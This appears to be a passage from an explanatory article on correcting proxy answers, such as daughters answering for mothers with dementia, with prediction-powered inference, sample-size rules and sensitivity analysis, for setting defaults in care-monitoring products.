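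Machine-learning researchers use a very similar method, called *prediction-powered inference*, with a model's predictions in place of the daughters' answers in the example. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) fixed k at 1, and *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) made it adjustable. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for simple averages, the first version is identical to a survey formula from 1976, and the second to what survey statisticians call the generalized regression estimator.

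The mathematics does not require the predictions to come from a machine. But these researchers tested the method on subjects such as galaxies, deforestation and income, where they could compare predictions with a trusted measurement. Using it for carers' answers about what someone wants is a proposal.

A team could also correct a language model's guesses about users in the same way. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version that uses a smaller survey of real people to correct AI predictions about a large population.

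### How many pairs?

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic write that their method always improves on using the trusted answers alone. That guarantee holds for large samples, while a team that turns to proxies usually has a small one. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out what happens when researchers have to estimate k from the same few pairs. If the answers follow a bell curve, the correction helps only when the correlation is above

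1 / √(n − 2)

With 25 pairs, the minimum correlation is 0.21. Using the same pairs to choose k and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make the margin too narrow. The team can avoid this by splitting the pairs in half and using each half to choose k for the other, but the split raises the minimum correlation to about 0.31.

Mani and colleagues compared methods in an illustration with yes-or-no answers. With 20 trusted answers, no method was best across the whole range of plausible accuracy, but with 50, the adjustable correction was best throughout. Fifty pairs therefore seems a more sensible target than 25, though the right number depends on how well proxies predict users' answers.

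*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives formulas for planning a study of this kind. For a simple average, the calculation is easy if the team has a very large number of unpaired proxies and knows the best k:

pairs needed = SD² × (1 − ρ²) / (target standard error)²

To get the standard error down to 2 points in the example, the team would need to interview 100 mothers if it didn't use daughters' answers, 84 mother-daughter pairs if their answers had a correlation of 0.4, or 36 pairs if the correlation were 0.8. Using daughters' answers greatly reduces the number of mothers the team has to interview only if those answers correlate strongly with the mothers' own.

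### When the pairs aren't typical

The correction works only if the paired families resemble the others. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this kind of mismatch, using data on 46,418 locations with known house prices. They treated only some of the prices as known, and made expensive houses up to ten times as likely to be among them. Every method they tried gave biased results, including an ordinary analysis of the known prices alone.

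The same could happen if mothers who dislike monitoring also turn down interviews about it. Their daughters may still answer, but the team couldn't tell from the data how much those daughters' views differ from their mothers'. Leaving out the daughters wouldn't solve the problem, because the mothers who did answer would still favor monitoring more than average. Song and colleagues advise researchers to compare the groups on whatever they can observe, but say that study design and outside knowledge have to justify the assumption.

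The interviews can also make the pairs atypical. Song and colleagues warn that the correction will be too small if predictions are more accurate in the trusted sample than elsewhere. If the 25 daughters hear their mothers' answers first and repeat them, their bias disappears, but the other daughters still have a bias of 15 points. With k at 0.8, the correction would then push the estimate 12 points too high. The team should interview mother and daughter separately, and ask the paired daughters the same questions as the others.

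The hardest cases are people who can't answer at all, because they have no answers of their own to compare with a proxy's. Hutchinson and colleagues excluded residents who scored below 10 out of 30 on the memory test because they lacked the capacity to consent. This ruled out three residents who had been willing to take part. The study therefore can't show how closely relatives' answers match the experience of people with severe dementia, for whom care homes are most likely to need a proxy.

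Statisticians can sometimes correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If only a few women with moderate dementia answer, the team can count each of them several times. But as Song and colleagues explain, this requires every kind of person to have some chance of being in the trusted sample. Women who can't answer have no chance of being in it, so there are no answers from them to weight.

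A correction estimated from milder cases will work poorly for more severe ones if the bias changes with severity, as the dementia studies suggest it might. Suppose daughters' answers are 5 points too high when their mothers have mild dementia and 20 points too high when it is moderate. With equal numbers of pairs from both groups and k at 1, a single correction would subtract 12.5 points from every daughter's answer. The estimate would then be 7.5 points too low for mothers with mild dementia and 7.5 points too high for those with moderate dementia. If both groups want the same amount of monitoring, the team would wrongly conclude that mothers with moderate dementia want 15 points more.

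Mozer proves that collecting more pairs doesn't remove this kind of error. The remedy is a separate correction for each group, which is possible for people with mild or moderate dementia but not for people who can't answer.

Leaving out proxies also distorts the results. *Multiple Chronic Medical Conditions and Health-Related Quality of Life in Older Adults* excluded 26,569 people because a proxy had completed at least one of their two surveys, and another 12,664 because of missing answers. The researchers analysed the remaining 27,334 and acknowledged that their findings apply only to healthier older people, since those they left out had reported more unhealthy days. A monitoring product based only on self-reports could likewise suit healthier people, who need it least.

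### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

If nobody can measure the bias for some users, the team can at least work out how much it matters. Suppose 60% of the women can answer and their corrected average is 40. The other 40% can't, and their daughters' answers average 70. Without any assumption about the daughters, the second group's true average M could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The average for all the women is

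0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × M

which must be between 24 and 64. These *bounds* are too wide to choose a default, but they are the most that the self-reports alone can establish.

A *sensitivity analysis* narrows the range by trying specific assumptions. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* describes one for a clinical trial that lacked quality-of-life scores for some patients. The researchers assumed that these patients' average score was the observed average plus an offset, and asked experts how large the offset might be. A design team could similarly vary the bias it assumes for the second group of daughters.

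| Assumed bias | Estimate for women who can't answer | Average for all women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 52 |
| 15, as in the pairs | 55 | 46 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the team will switch the alerts on by default only if the average is above 50. This requires the daughters' bias to be below 5 points for all the women together, or below 20 for just the women who can't answer. The pairs suggest a bias of 15, but with a correlation of 0.4, an estimate from 25 pairs has a margin of error of about 9 points. The bias could also be larger when dementia is severe. The team therefore can't set the default for the women who can't answer from these data alone and needs other evidence, such as how the women behave when the alerts are on.

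If the team asks only nurses and relatives how biased the daughters are, these experts may share the daughters' bias. Asking people with milder dementia and independent advocates would give a better range of estimates, although they would also be guessing.

Sometimes proxy answers make little difference to the result. *How much can we learn about missing data?*, an analysis of a psychiatric trial, used proxy scores to help fill in for missing patients. The estimated treatment effect was −0.30 with a standard deviation of 1.09, and adding the proxies hardly changed it. Researchers who find this don't need to settle how biased the proxies are.

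### Averages can hide people

Even a perfectly corrected average could lead to a bad default. If 70% of mothers rate the alerts at 20 and 30% rate them at 90, the average is 41, which matches neither group's rating. A team should estimate both the average score and the share of users who would refuse the alerts. The same correction works for shares if each refusal counts as 1 and every other answer as 0. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues also give versions for medians and other points in the distribution.

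Proxies may also make users look more alike than they are. In the Kathmandu study by Budha and Ghimire, the standard deviation of scores for social life was 8.1 for children's answers and 2.7 for their parents' answers. Subtracting the average gap from every parent's answer would fix the average but leave the spread far too small, so it would miss many of the children doing unusually well or badly.

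A correction for the average is also no way to find out what one particular mother wants. The best prediction from her daughter's answer has a typical error of

20 × √(1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.4, the error is 18.3 points, hardly better than the 20 points from assuming that every mother is average. Even at 0.8, the error is 12 points. The team can use proxies to choose a product's starting setting, but it still has to ask each woman who can answer.

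Small groups may not appear among the pairs. If 5% of users belong to a community with different views on privacy, a random sample of 25 pairs has a 28% chance of including none of them. The team can recruit extra pairs from such groups and weight them so they don't count too heavily in the overall average.

Mozer recommends collecting more trusted answers where prediction errors vary most, a rule that dates from 1934. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 in one group and 30 in another of the same size, about 6 of 25 pairs should come from the first group and 19 from the second. This split gives the most precise overall average, but it can leave too few pairs to say much about the first group.

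### Different weights for different topics

How well proxy answers correlate with users' own answers varies by topic, so a proxy can deserve weight on one question and almost none on another. If the Kathmandu study's agreement figures were correlations, adding 400 parents to 25 parent-child pairs would improve the estimate about as much as surveying 14 more children for physical problems, but less than one more for school. The school figure, 0.17, is below the minimum correlation that Mani and colleagues calculated for 25 pairs, so using the parents' answers could make the estimate worse.

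The bias also differs between topics. In Berridge's ten families, children open to location tracking outnumbered mothers open to it by one, but for cameras the gap was six. A correction based on the tracking question would lower the children's support for cameras from 70% to 60%, but only 10% of their mothers would accept a camera.

*Design and measurement in a study of war exposure, health, and aging*, a study in Vietnam, let proxies answer factual questions for older people too frail to be interviewed, but not subjective ones, such as whether the person felt depressed or was happy in their marriage. If an AI system used the same rule, a daughter could say whether her mother has ever got lost, but not whether her mother wants someone to track her.

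That rule is a good default, except for someone who has never been able to express a view. The formula for w assumes that self-reports are unbiased, so a team shouldn't use it for a factual question, such as how many times the women fell, if some of them forget their falls.

How many questions go unanswered also depends on who the proxy is. In *Data quality in centenarian research*, a Swiss study of people aged 100 or more, the odds of unanswered questions were about seven times as high when the proxy wasn't a relative as when it was the person's child, though the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 24. A team shouldn't judge proxies by how complete their forms are, because a paid carer who leaves a question blank may be more honest than a son or daughter who guesses.

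### A procedure for a design team

A team can put these ideas into practice in five steps:

1. **Ask the user first.** Decide in advance when a proxy may take over. Lapin and colleagues describe guidance for one family of health questionnaires that moves from self-report, to self-report with help from someone neutral, to self-report with help from someone familiar, and only then to a proxy.
2. **Tag every answer.** Record who spoke, how they know the user, how much they helped, and whether they were predicting the user's answer, giving their own opinion or stating their own need. The Vietnamese interviewers noted after each section how far a proxy had assisted, because people may need help with only part of an interview. Without tags, a team could mistake a switch from user to proxy for a change of mind.
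3. **Collect pairs.** Choose the families at random where possible, interview the two people separately, and ask about the actual feature. Aim for about 50 pairs, and more if the team wants to correct different groups separately.
4. **Report results with and without proxies.** Show the users' average, the proxies' average and the corrected average side by side. Give a range for users who can't answer, and state which assumptions would change the default.
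5. **Reopen the default after use.** Set a date before launch, ask a new sample of pairs who have lived with the system, and count how often users and carers change the setting.

The last step matters because people's views of a system can change once they have used it, and the bias in proxy answers can change too. For example, a daughter who gets ten pointless alerts a day may become less keen on the system than her mother is. People can leave a setting unchanged without approving of it, so counting changes to settings can't replace asking the new sample.

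The evidence for these steps varies widely. Statisticians have proved that the correction removes bias from an average when the pairs are a random sample, and have tested it on data where they knew the right answer. Health researchers have collected pairs and distinguished between perspectives for decades, though Lapin and colleagues note that many studies still don't record which perspective the proxy took. The complete procedure and its use for people's values are both proposals.

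A team can test the correction cheaply on its own users. It could interview 200 mother-daughter pairs, hide 150 of the mothers' answers, and use the other 50 pairs to estimate the average for all 200 mothers. Repeating this with many random splits would show whether the corrected average is usually closer to the actual average for all 200 than the average of the 50 mothers alone. If it isn't, the team should leave out the daughters' answers and spend the money on interviewing more mothers.
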